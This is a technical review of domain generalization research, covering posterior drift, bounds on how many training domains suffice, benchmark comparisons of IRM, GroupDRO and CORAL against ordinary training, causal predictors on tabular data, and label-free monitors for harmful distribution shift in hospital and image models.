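An invariant model is useful only if some informative relation holds everywhere. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study the opposite case, posterior drift, a form of concept shift in which the best answer to the same input differs between domains. For example, two people may read the same sentence and disagree about whether it is positive. If each person is a domain, no model that sees only the sentence can agree with both.

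They compare the best model that sees only the input with the best model that also has some information about the domain, such as the reader's age. The first model's error rate is higher by at least

γ · ε / 2.

Here γ is the smallest gap in probability between the best answer and the next best, and ε is the chance that the best answer to the same input differs between two randomly chosen domain descriptions. The division by 2 arises because, when the best answers differ, a single answer can be best for at most one of the two domains.

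Suppose readers belong to two equally large groups that disagree about 30% of sentences, and each reader gives their group's usual answer 80% of the time. Then γ is 0.6 and ε is 0.15, so knowing a reader's group must reduce the error rate by at least 4.5 percentage points. The actual reduction is 9 points, because on disputed sentences a model that ignores the group is wrong about half the time, compared with 20% for a model that uses it.

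If the best answer is the same in every domain, knowing the domain has no such advantage, and ordinary training on pooled data is enough, given a flexible model and plenty of data. The best answer can stay the same even when the probabilities change. After the laboratory introduced its new troponin test, the risk for an older patient with a positive result fell from 77% to 58%, but "heart attack" was still the more likely answer. Knowing which test the hospital used would not have improved a yes-or-no answer, although doctors who needed the probability would still have had to recalibrate.

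Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on sentences that 1,481 people had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale. A model trained on the pooled data matched 49.1% of the test ratings, and IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL did no better. Adding each rater's demographic profile to the input, including facts such as age and where they grew up, raised accuracy to 90.5%, a surprisingly large gain. On Amazon reviews, giving the model 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. On pictures of objects in different artistic styles, where the best answer doesn't depend on the style, adding a description of the style helped small models slightly and the largest ones hardly at all.

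Those extra reviews had no ratings, so a model can learn something about a new domain from unlabelled inputs. A chest-pain model could likewise learn about a new hospital from the share of its troponin tests that are positive, but only if some of the model's training hospitals used the old test and others used the new one.

### How many domains, and how many cases in each

The theorems on IRM and calibration concern models that work in any new environment of the assumed kind, however extreme. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, require only an acceptable error rate in most new domains, and assume that new and old domains are drawn at random from the same population. They also assume that at least one model available to the developers has an error rate somewhat below the acceptable level in every domain. They don't require any feature to be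 invariant.

Their answer depends on the domain shattering dimension. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 20%, with a margin of 5 points. A set of hospitals is shattered if, however it is split into two groups, the developers' collection of models includes one with an error rate below 15% at every hospital in the first group and above 20% at every hospital in the second. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. If it is large, a model can do well at every training hospital and still fail at many others. If no model's error rate differs by more than 5 points between hospitals, the dimension is at most 1.

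With n training domains and dimension d, the share of new domains where the error rate is too high is at most a constant times

(d · log² n + log(1/δ)) / n,

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound that nearly matches, for a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter limit on error. Doubling the number of domains therefore cuts the share of failures by nearly half. The result doesn't give an engineer an actual number of domains, because the constant is unspecified and the dimension is hard to compute.

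The bound holds for a model trained to minimise its largest error in any training domain, as in GroupDRO. It can fail for a model trained on the pooled data, because pooled training minimises the average error. Suppose one model is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while another is never wrong in half the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Pooled training would choose the second, because its average error is only 25%.

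Dwork and colleagues want to carry research from well-funded medical centres to remote communities, where the assumption of random sampling is least plausible. Hospitals that share research data tend to be large and well equipped, so a small rural hospital is not a random draw from the same population. Next year's patients are not a random draw from past years' patients either.

Two preprints from September 2026 address how many cases each domain needs. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a minimum of a/E + b, where E is the number of domains. Each domain would need fewer cases as E grows, but never fewer than b. However, the proof wrongly assumes that one model trained on all the domains has a training loss no higher than the average loss of separate models fitted to each domain. The shared model's loss can equal that average but can't be lower.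 If Y = X in one domain and Y = 1 − X in another, separate models make no mistakes and a shared model is wrong half the time, however many cases there are. The formula is therefore unreliable under posterior drift, although Zheng means it to cover domains with different best classifiers.

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, argues plausibly that a heavier penalty on complex models makes training error a better guide to expected error when cases are few, but the paper's bound is too tight to be true. If a model that is wrong half the time is tested on one case from each of 100 nearly identical domains, the bound implies a 95% chance that its observed error rate will be no more than about 0.1 percentage points above its true error rate. The standard error of the observed rate is 5 points.

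Both preprints add a term to their error bounds for the distance between the training domains and the new ones, and no amount of training data reduces this term. It follows from a standard inequality but is too loose to be of much use. For the laboratory's new troponin test, the term in the small-sample bound is 0.50, which would allow the error rate to rise by 50 percentage points. The actual rise is 4.8 points, from 11.5% to 16.3%.

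### Working with three to ten domains

An engineer who trains a linear model on data from ten hospitals can apply the IRM theorem if there are at most nine spurious features, and the calibration theorem if there are at most four. With three hospitals, the limits are two and one. These limits might be realistic for a risk score with a dozen well-understood inputs, but the engineer would have to know how many of the inputs are spurious, and neither theorem provides a way to find out. A network that reads images can have hundreds of spurious features, so neither theorem applies to it.

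A few domains can be enough to reject a model. If patients with a score of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time at one hospital and 95% at another, a sample of about 140 such patients from each hospital gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An engineer who detects it knows that the model needs either different features or separate recalibration at each hospital.

Approving a model for use at new hospitals requires testing it at many hospitals. Suppose an engineer tests a finished model at n randomly chosen hospitals that were not used in training, with enough patients at each to measure its error accurately, and it passes at all of them. The engineer can then be 95% confident that the share of hospitals where the model would fail is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 63% for three test hospitals and 26% for ten, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. A model that passed at all ten would therefore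 still need to be checked against outcomes at the next hospital that uses it.

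## Benchmark tests of invariant-feature methods

Few developers could test a model at 59 hospitals, so most of the evidence on invariant-feature methods comes from public benchmarks. These usually use a leave-one-domain-out design. With labelled data from four hospitals, for example, researchers train a model on three, measure its accuracy at the fourth, and repeat until each hospital has been held out once. The method's score is the average of the four accuracies. A random split would put patients from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so a model could score well by learning incidental patterns specific to those hospitals. The leave-one-domain-out score does not measure calibration, though, and it predicts performance at a fifth hospital only if that hospital differs from the others in much the same way as they differ from each other.

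### Nine methods under equal conditions

By 2020 new methods were appearing every year, but they were tested with different datasets, networks and tuning rules, so their results could not be compared. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a testbed called DomainBed and compared nine methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Two of the datasets contain handwritten digits, coloured as in the IRM experiment in one and rotated by up to 75 degrees in the other. The other five contain ordinary pictures. For example, PACS has art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in different places.

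For each method and each hidden domain, the study drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the strength of the penalty, trained a network with each, and kept one of the 20. It then repeated the whole process twice more with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 networks.

Ordinary training beat the best published result on all four collections for which the paper gives a comparison. On PACS, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the previous best. The comparison was not equal, because the paper used a larger network than most earlier work and altered the training images more heavily. The paper notes that the older methods might also improve with the same changes. The table compares methods on equal terms, showing average accuracy over all seven collections for six of the nine methods. The other three did about as well. Each column uses a different rule for choosing among the 20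 networks.

| Method | Best on unused cases from the training domains | Best on a training domain left out | Best on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

Under every model-selection rule, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. The theory of posterior drift predicts this result when the best label for an image doesn't depend on the domain, as when a cartoon of a dog is still labelled "dog". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the coloured digits are the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain clearly affects the relation between image and label.

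They also doubt that all of these tasks are realistic. They remark that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few.

### Choosing a network without seeing the test domain

The rule for choosing a network affects the results more than the method does. IRM ranks eighth of nine under the first rule and second under the third. This improvement comes entirely from the coloured digits, where its accuracy rises from 51.8% to 70.2%. Without them, IRM would be almost two percentage points behind ordinary training even under the third rule.

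Each of the three coloured environments is held out for testing in turn. When the one with reversed colours is held out, as in the original IRM experiment, selecting for accuracy in the training domains yields a network that relies on colour and classifies about 10% of the test images correctly. In the other two cases, one training environment has the colours reversed. Colour is then nearly useless in the pooled data, so the network has to use shape, which gives the correct label 75% of the time. These three accuracies average 53%, and all nine methods scored about 52%.

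So IRM may well have produced a network that used shape, but the rule would have rejected it for its lower training accuracy. The second rule, which tests each candidate on a held-out training environment, did even worse (34.2% for ordinary training and 36.3% for IRM). With two training environments, holding one out leaves only one to train on, so a method that relies on comparing environments cannot do so.

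Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the third rule a valid way to benchmark, because it uses labelled cases from the test domain. They limit this use by evaluating each of the 20 networks on the test domain only once. They conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. The lack of such a rule is especially serious for invariance penalties, because their effect depends so much on their strength.

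### Tumour slides from a fifth hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets whose shifts arise in real use, across cameras, hospitals, countries and users. One, Camelyon17, has about 450,000 small images cut from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to predict whether the centre of an image contains tumour tissue, as half the images do. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the data for choosing settings, and the fifth, whose slides look least like the rest, supplies the test data. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs.

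| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| GroupDRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

Ordinary training scored 23 points lower at the fifth hospital than at the training hospitals, and none of the three other methods did better there. CORAL scored 11 points below ordinary training, a gap more than three times its standard error, while GroupDRO's 2-point gap could be due to chance. At the fourth hospital, all three methods scored slightly higher than ordinary training, so researchers with data from only four hospitals might have recommended them.

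The 23-point gap probably overstates the effect of changing hospital, because the images behind the 93.2% came from the same slides as the training images, and new slides would be harder even at the same hospital. Koh and colleagues got a better estimate by moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, which raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. Adding one labelled slide, with perhaps 5,000 of the small images, therefore improved accuracy at the new hospital, which no penalty had done. The result supports updating a model with local data, although a pathologist has to mark the tumours on the slide first.

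These experiments tested only mild forms of invariance. Koh and colleagues used the fourth hospital to choose the strength of the penalty, and for both CORAL and IRM they selected the lowest value they had tried. Accuracy at the fourth hospital was also a poor predictor of accuracy at the fifth, since networks that differed only in their random starting point had similar accuracy at the fourth but very different accuracy at the fifth.

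Knowing what has changed helps more. The main source of variation in the dataset is differences in how hospitals stain their slides. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on the same underlying slides in which varying the colours of the training images closed the performance gap between hospitals.

Results on the other nine datasets were similar, except on wildlife-camera photographs, where IRM scored 15.1 and ordinary training scored 31.0 on a scale that weights rare and common species equally. Koh and colleagues suspect that the software's estimate of IRM's penalty is biased when some cameras have few pictures. The training data came from 243 cameras, so a shortage of environments can't explain IRM's low score.

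The exception is a collection of online comments, some of them toxic. The score, which is accuracy for the demographic group the model serves worst, rose from 56.0% with ordinary training to 66.3% with IRM and 70.0% with GroupDRO. Every group already appears in the training data, so the task is to serve known groups evenly rather than cope with a new domain, and GroupDRO is designed for that task. The gain for IRM may have little to do with invariance, because the software also gave each group equal weight in training.

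### Splitting the error into parts

A low score at a new hospital doesn't show which part of the model failed. A network first turns an image into features, and its last layer, the classifier, turns the features into a prediction. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the two by measuring four errors, each at least as large as the one before on average. The differences between them add up to the total:

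error in the new domain = e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

The table shows the calculation for an invented model.

| What they measure | Error | Part |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the training hospitals | 4% | e₀ = 4 |
| Error at the new hospital, with the best classifier for that hospital alone | 9% | e₁ = 5 |
| Error at the new hospital, with the best single classifier for old and new hospitals | 12% | e₂ = 3 |
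| Error at the new hospital, with the classifier that training produced | 27% | e₃ = 15 |

If e₁ is large, the features do not separate sick from healthy patients at the new hospital, and no classifier can correct for that. If e₃ is large, a good shared classifier exists but training failed to find it. In this example, the hospital could reduce the error from 27% to 9% by fitting a new classifier to its own labelled cases without changing the rest of the network. Unlike recalibration, this can change the order in which the model ranks patients.

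Galstyan and colleagues gave each environment in their version of the coloured digits its own random colours. Nearly every method made the features look alike across the training environments, but the features of unseen environments were still easy to distinguish from these, and the error in unseen environments was usually above 80%. The error components e₀ and e₁ were close to zero, so a new classifier would have solved the problem. One method, which penalises any statistical dependence between the features and the domain, had an error of only 9% in new environments when the penalty was set to the right strength.

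On the tumour slides, the features of different hospitals became more alike during training, even without a penalty, but this didn't help. The largest part of the error was usually e₁, which means the features had become worse at separating tumour from healthy tissue at a new hospital. Early in training, while the features still differed between hospitals, e₃ was the largest part at the fifth hospital.

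This led Galstyan and colleagues to suggest keeping a rich set of features fixed and changing only the classifier. They froze the general features a network had learned from ImageNet photographs and trained only a classifier on data from the three hospitals. The table gives the error rates at the two hospitals not used in training.

| Features and training | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
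| Learned from the slides, ordinary training | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Frozen, ordinary training | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Frozen, ordinary training without a penalty on large weights | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Frozen, IRM | 14.7% | 8.1% |
| Frozen, GroupDRO | 14.0% | 7.8% |

The improvement at the fifth hospital is far larger than the differences between methods, but most of it comes from the features. Better tuning of the classifier also helped, mainly at the fourth hospital, while neither IRM nor GroupDRO improved results further. The experiment changed the network's design along with its features and included only two unseen hospitals, both of which the researchers examined during their analysis. They present their advice as a hypothesis.

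With the frozen features, the fifth hospital became the easier of the two. The distance to a new domain therefore depends on both the features and the data.

### What pretrained networks have already seen

Almost all current image models start from a network that someone else pretrained on a large dataset. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the standard definition of domain generalization doesn't address pretrained weights, which can leak information about a supposedly unseen test domain.

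In DomainBed's PACS results, ordinary training reached 97.8% accuracy when photographs were the hidden domain, 88.1% for art, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs, so it had in effect already seen the domain with the highest score, though photographs may also be easier to classify. A model pretrained on images from across the web will probably have seen many cartoons and sketches too, so a high score on them would be little evidence of how well it handles a domain that is new to it.

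Leakage cannot explain the result on tumour slides, because ImageNet is a collection of everyday photographs. Pretraining can evidently produce features that carry over to an unfamiliar kind of image. A hospital, however, needs to know whether a model will still work with a stain or scanner that did not exist when the pretraining data were collected, rather than whether its success on today's slides counts as generalisation. A benchmark whose test domains were in the pretraining data can't show whether it will.

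Recent methods use pretraining deliberately. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* that a pretrained network scatters pictures of the same kind of object from different domains but keeps them connected, and that ordinary training on a few domains leaves many pictures hard to tell apart. Their method pulls together the features of same-class pictures from different training domains and keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network. They report that it beats the best earlier methods on five standard benchmarks, even when the training data don't record which domain each picture came from. If so, gains on these benchmarks no longer depend on comparing labelled environments, the step that the theory of invariance relies on. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from domains that the pretrained network had already seen.

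*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark study of models that combine several kinds of input, repeats the earlier criticism of the older methods. It says that DomainBed, which by then had grown to 14 algorithms, showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. It also cites WILDS as evidence that large gaps remain under natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. The study tests nine multimodal methods under a common protocol for data splits, settings and model selection, much as DomainBed did for images six years earlier.

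### Causes and other predictors in tables

Invariant-feature methods ought to work best on tables of patient or census records, which have few inputs with known meanings, so a developer can pick the causes of the outcome by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, they compared models that used only the features they had selected as causes of the outcome with models that used all the features.

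The models trained on all the features were more accurate than those trained only on causal features in every case, both in the training domain and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between the two domains. Methods designed to exploit causality did no better than ordinary models trained on the same causal features. Algorithms that search the data for causes either failed to run or picked variables that worked no better than the hand-picked ones.

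The chest-pain example shows how a model with an unstable feature can still be more accurate in a new domain than a model without it. When the laboratory changes its troponin test, the accuracy of the model with age and troponin falls from 88.5% to 83.7% at the same 50% threshold as before. The model with age alone never predicts a heart attack, and its accuracy stays at 80%.

The age-only model in that example at least keeps its accuracy. The causal models of Nastl and Hardt did not, and *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) offers a reason. Several of the features that Nastl and Hardt chose as causes show concept shift, which means that the features' relation to the outcome differs between domains. Nastl and Hardt did not check for this before including them. On this view, their study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these datasets,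 but it doesn't test how well causal models generalise when the assumptions hold. The models that used all the features also benefited from stable features that were not causes.

The objection is fair, but it is little help to a developer who selects causes by judgement, because Nastl and Hardt selected them the same way. They also report that their results hold when they allow for mistakes in labelling variables as causal. Even a real cause can have an unstable relation to the outcome if the data omit other causes, and a survey used to predict income or employment must omit many. The narrower idea of Peters and colleagues still stands, which is to test whether a relation is stable rather than assume it is because the relation seems causal.

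Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, tuning each method with 100 trials per task. A well-tuned ordinary model was less accurate in the new domain. The smallest drop was 1.3 points, for predicting income in other regions of the United States, and the largest was 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer their next question correctly. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points for predicting readmission of diabetic patients who had entered hospital by a different route.

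Ten of the tasks had enough training domains for methods such as IRM, V-REx and CORAL. No method consistently beat ordinary gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Some methods narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new domains, but they did so by being less accurate in the old one, so the size of the gap alone is a misleading measure of progress. The comparison is a little unfair to the invariance penalties because Gardner and colleagues applied them to plain neural networks. However, a first attempt to combine such methods with stronger networks produced similar results.

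The gap was largest where the frequency of the outcome had changed most (correlation about 0.7). Accuracy in the old domain and the change in outcome frequency together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new domain. Part of this is arithmetic, because accuracy can fall without any fault in the model's features. A model that correctly classifies 60% of people with the outcome and 95% of those without it is right 88% of the time if a fifth of people have the outcome, but only 77.5% of the time if half do.

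A hospital could correct the model's probabilities for this kind of change after deployment, once it knew the new outcome rate. TableShift doesn't test this correction, because its rules allow no data from the new domain. It does include methods meant to prepare a model for changed outcome rates during training, and these often lowered accuracy in both domains.

### Whether the benchmarks can reward invariance

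Miller, Taori and colleagues report in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that, across many models, accuracy in the training domains is strongly correlated with accuracy in a new domain, so the models tend to lie near a rising line when the two are plotted against each other. Gardner and colleagues found the same for tabular data, with a correlation of 0.81. Where this pattern holds, the most accurate model in the training domains is usually the most accurate in the new one too, and a method that gives up training-domain accuracy for invariance also loses accuracy in the new domain.

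Salaudeen and colleagues ask in the title of a 2025 paper whether benchmarks with accuracy on the line are misspecified. The coloured digits show what is at stake. Shape is right for 75% of images everywhere, and colour is right for 85% of the training images and for a share c of the test images. Suppose a model follows colour on a random share s of images and shape on the rest. Its accuracies are

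training: 0.75 + 0.10 · s

test: 0.75 + (c − 0.75) · s.

As s increases, training accuracy always rises. Test accuracy also rises if c is above 0.75, so the points lie on a rising line. With c = 0.80, for instance, colour has become less reliable and is therefore a spurious feature by any definition, but a model that uses it still beats one that doesn't. The line slopes downwards, and invariance improves test accuracy, only when c is below 0.75. A benchmark with a real shift and a real spurious feature may therefore be unable to show any benefit from removing that feature.

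The choice of training domains affects benchmark results just as much. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes how standard methods perform when researchers add a fourth environment to the coloured digits. If colour has its usual relationship to the label in the added environment, the methods still do far worse in the reversed environment than in the others. If colour is reversed in the added environment too, most of the difference disappears.

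Invariance methods have failed on benchmarks where models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, but this is weak evidence against them for shifts that reverse the relation between a feature and the label. The benchmarks may also cover too few kinds of shift. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* mentions NICO++, a later image benchmark whose measurements of covariate and concept shift showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range.

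This defence raises a problem for model selection, however. In a test that rewards invariance, higher accuracy in the training domains goes with lower accuracy in the test domain, so a developer who has only the training domains would choose the wrong model. That happened with the coloured digits in DomainBed, where IRM's advantage appeared only when the researchers used the test domain to choose the network. The tumour slides are also difficult for the defence to explain. Galstyan and colleagues found practically no correlation there between accuracy at the fourth hospital and at the fifth, so a positive correlation between those two hospitals can't be why the invariance methods did no better than ordinary training.

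No one knows how often real shifts reverse a useful relation. These benchmarks can't answer the question, because WILDS and TableShift include only datasets in which ordinary models lose accuracy, and models can lose accuracy without a reversal. A developer with data from several hospitals can look for a reversal by training a range of models on all but one hospital, ranking them by accuracy at the training hospitals, and checking whether the ranking reverses at the remaining one. If it does, the models that ranked highest in training probably rely on something that fails at the new hospital, which is a reason to try an invariance penalty. If the ranking holds, ordinary training is the better choice for hospitals like that one.

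## Experiments on detecting harm without labels

A hospital may have to monitor a model before outcomes are known, regardless of how the developer chose it. Label-free monitors cannot detect a pure concept shift. But experiments can show how often harmful shifts also change something measurable without labels, and whether a monitor can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

### Comparing new data with old

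The simplest label-free monitor tests whether a sample of old cases and a sample of new ones come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several versions of this test on images. Tests on thousands of raw pixels have little power, so most methods first reduced each image to a few numbers. Some used statistical summaries of the pixels. Another used the model's ten class probabilities, an idea taken from Lipton and colleagues' work on label shift.

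The monitor then compared the old and new values of each number with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of old images and 45% of new ones get a probability below 0.1 for "dog", the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. The monitor divided its 5% false-alarm rate among the ten tests, so it raised an alarm only if at least one p-value was below 0.5%.

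Rabanser and colleagues simulated ten kinds of shift on MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of them affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The best detector overall used the model's own probabilities. Averaged over all the shifts, it raised an alarm in 19% of tests with 10 new images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. A separate classifier trained to tell old images from new ones raised one in 21% of tests with 100 images and 51% with 1,000. The table shows how much the best detector's results varied with the kind of shift.

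| Simulated shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

The third row shows a label shift, the only kind of change for which this detector has theoretical support. It is hard to detect because it can be very small. For example, removing a tenth of the images in one of ten classes removes only about 1% of the data.

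Some alarms were for changes that did no harm. In one test, Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides, treating views from one half of the circle as old data and views from the other half as new. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. They also raised an alarm for MNIST's standard split into training and test images, which researchers had treated as random for years. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. With enough data, a test can detect almost any difference, so a busy hospital would get more of these alarms than a quiet one.

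Rabanser and colleagues used labels to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. They checked the model's predictions on the images that the old-versus-new classifier was most confident were new. They report needing labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the images in the sample. However, the labeled images are the most unusual ones rather than a random sample, so a model can do badly on them and still do well overall.

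### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach is to estimate the model's accuracy directly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) does this with a threshold on the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 85 of 100 labelled cases from before deployment. The developer sets the threshold, say 0.70, so that 15 of those cases fall below it, matching the number of errors. If 24 of the next 100 unlabelled cases fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 76%. The method matches only the number of errors, so the 15 least confident predictions need not be the 15 wrong ones.

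Garg and colleagues tested the method on distorted images, newly collected versions of old datasets, and the real shifts in WILDS. They report that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the estimate is correct only if the share of predictions below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift. They also prove that no estimate made without labels can be right under every shift.

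The chest-pain model, for example, is wrong for 11.5% of patients in training if it predicts a heart attack whenever the risk exceeds 50%. It is least confident about younger patients with a positive test, who make up 8.5% of the total, and next about older patients with a positive test, who make up 15.5%. To reach 11.5%, the hospital must count everyone in the younger group and about a fifth of the older group, picked at random because they all have the same score. The table compares the result with a simpler estimate, 100% minus the model's average confidence.

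| | Actual error | Threshold estimate | Average-confidence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Older patients arrive | 12.4% | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Disease half as common | 7.9% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| New laboratory test | 16.3% | 23.0% | 17.1% |

When older patients arrive, the error rises but the threshold estimate falls, because there are fewer of the younger patients whom the method counts in full. Average confidence is exactly right in that row because the model is still calibrated. The threshold method has difficulty with a model that has only four possible scores. Neural networks are seldom calibrated in a new domain, which makes average confidence less reliable for them and presumably explains why the threshold did better in the experiments.

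### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Two models agree on a case if they predict the same class, which a developer can check without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on the finding that models' accuracies in a new domain, plotted against their accuracies in the old one, tend to lie near a straight line. When they do, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks also lie near a line, and the two lines are nearly the same. A developer can therefore find the line from agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy in the new domain.

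For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of old cases and 80% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 65%. The line through these points is

new = 1.5 · old − 55,

so a network with 86% accuracy on old cases should have about 74% on new ones. (With only two pairs a line always fits, so a real estimate needs many more networks.) The paper reports that this method predicted accuracy better than the best existing ones. It doesn't claim that the pattern is universal, and the match between the two lines appears to be specific to neural networks.

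The method fails if agreement and accuracy follow different lines. Unlabelled data can show whether the agreement rates form a line, but not whether accuracy follows the same one. For example, if several networks have all learned to classify the coloured digits by colour, they will still agree with each other when the colours are reversed, but most of their answers will be wrong.

### Alarms based on disagreement

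A monitor can also use disagreement between models to trigger an alarm, without estimating accuracy. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, called D3M. It relies on the idea that many slightly different models could have fitted the training data about equally well. If these models disagree much more about new cases than about old ones, the training data provide little information about the new cases, and the deployed model's answers for them are less trustworthy.

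The method has three steps:

1. **Training.** The developer trains a network whose last layer gives a distribution of possible scores for each case instead of a single score. The deployed model uses the average prediction.
2. **Calibration.** The developer takes a batch of old cases that played no part in training, say 50, and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. For each set, they calculate the share of cases on which it differs from the deployed model, and they keep the largest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how large the maximum normally gets.
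3. **Deployment.** The hospital does the same calculation for each batch of 50 new cases. It raises an alarm if the maximum is higher than in 90% of the old batches, which should give a false-alarm rate of 10% when nothing has changed.

For instance, if the largest disagreement was below 18% in nine out of ten old batches, a new batch with 26% disagreement would raise an alarm. The hospital needs neither labels nor the original training data at this stage, which helps where privacy rules prevent it from keeping patient records.

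Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that were known to reduce accuracy. They applied a heart-disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. They also applied an image model trained on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble the original as closely as possible, and a tumour model to images from the fifth hospital in the Camelyon17 data. The table gives the share of batches that raised an alarm.

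| Method | Batch size | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tumour slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities | 50 | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 50 | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 50 | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| D3M | 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The output-probability test, the best method in the 2018 experiments, was almost useless on CIFAR-10.1, where its detection rate of 12% was close to the 10% expected from false alarms alone. The two methods based on disagreement, Detectron and D3M, did far better. Detectron, the older method, often did slightly better than D3M with small batches, but it needs the training data and has to train new models during deployment.

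Two choices made D3M look better in these figures. Nguyen and colleagues counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on old data, and kept training until they had ten. A hospital could do the same, because it can measure false alarms on old data. But they also chose D3M's settings partly by how well those settings detected the harmful shift, which a hospital couldn't do because it has no examples of a failure that hasn't happened yet. They acknowledge that D3M is sensitive to its settings and that its results vary. For heart disease with batches of 50, the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points.

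The theory offers less protection than the word "reliably" in the title suggests. It assumes that the right answer for each input never changes, which rules out concept shift. The proof that more disagreement means more error is also flawed. It requires the disagreement between two models to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new input distributions, defined as the largest change in the probability of any event. But disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than that distance. The false-alarm guarantee therefore covers shifts that don't increase disagreement, and a shift that increases disagreement without increasing error can still cause alarms.

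Experiments are therefore needed to show whether D3M ignores harmless shifts, and the three in the table can't show this because all the shifts were harmful. Nguyen and colleagues also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on earlier years lost little or no performance in later half-years, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the methods they compared it with. In a second test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85 to the new data. Performance dropped clearly, and every method detected it.

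The first test supports D3M, but the second was easy because 14-day mortality was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one. The tests paired a small harmless shift with a large harmful one, so a monitor that measured only the size of the shift could have done well on both. A large harmless shift and a small harmful one would have been a better test.

### Twelve years of hospital records

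If a model's performance usually changes when the data does, a hospital could use changes in the data as a warning. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* looks for this link in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The study covers 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, with death in hospital as the outcome.

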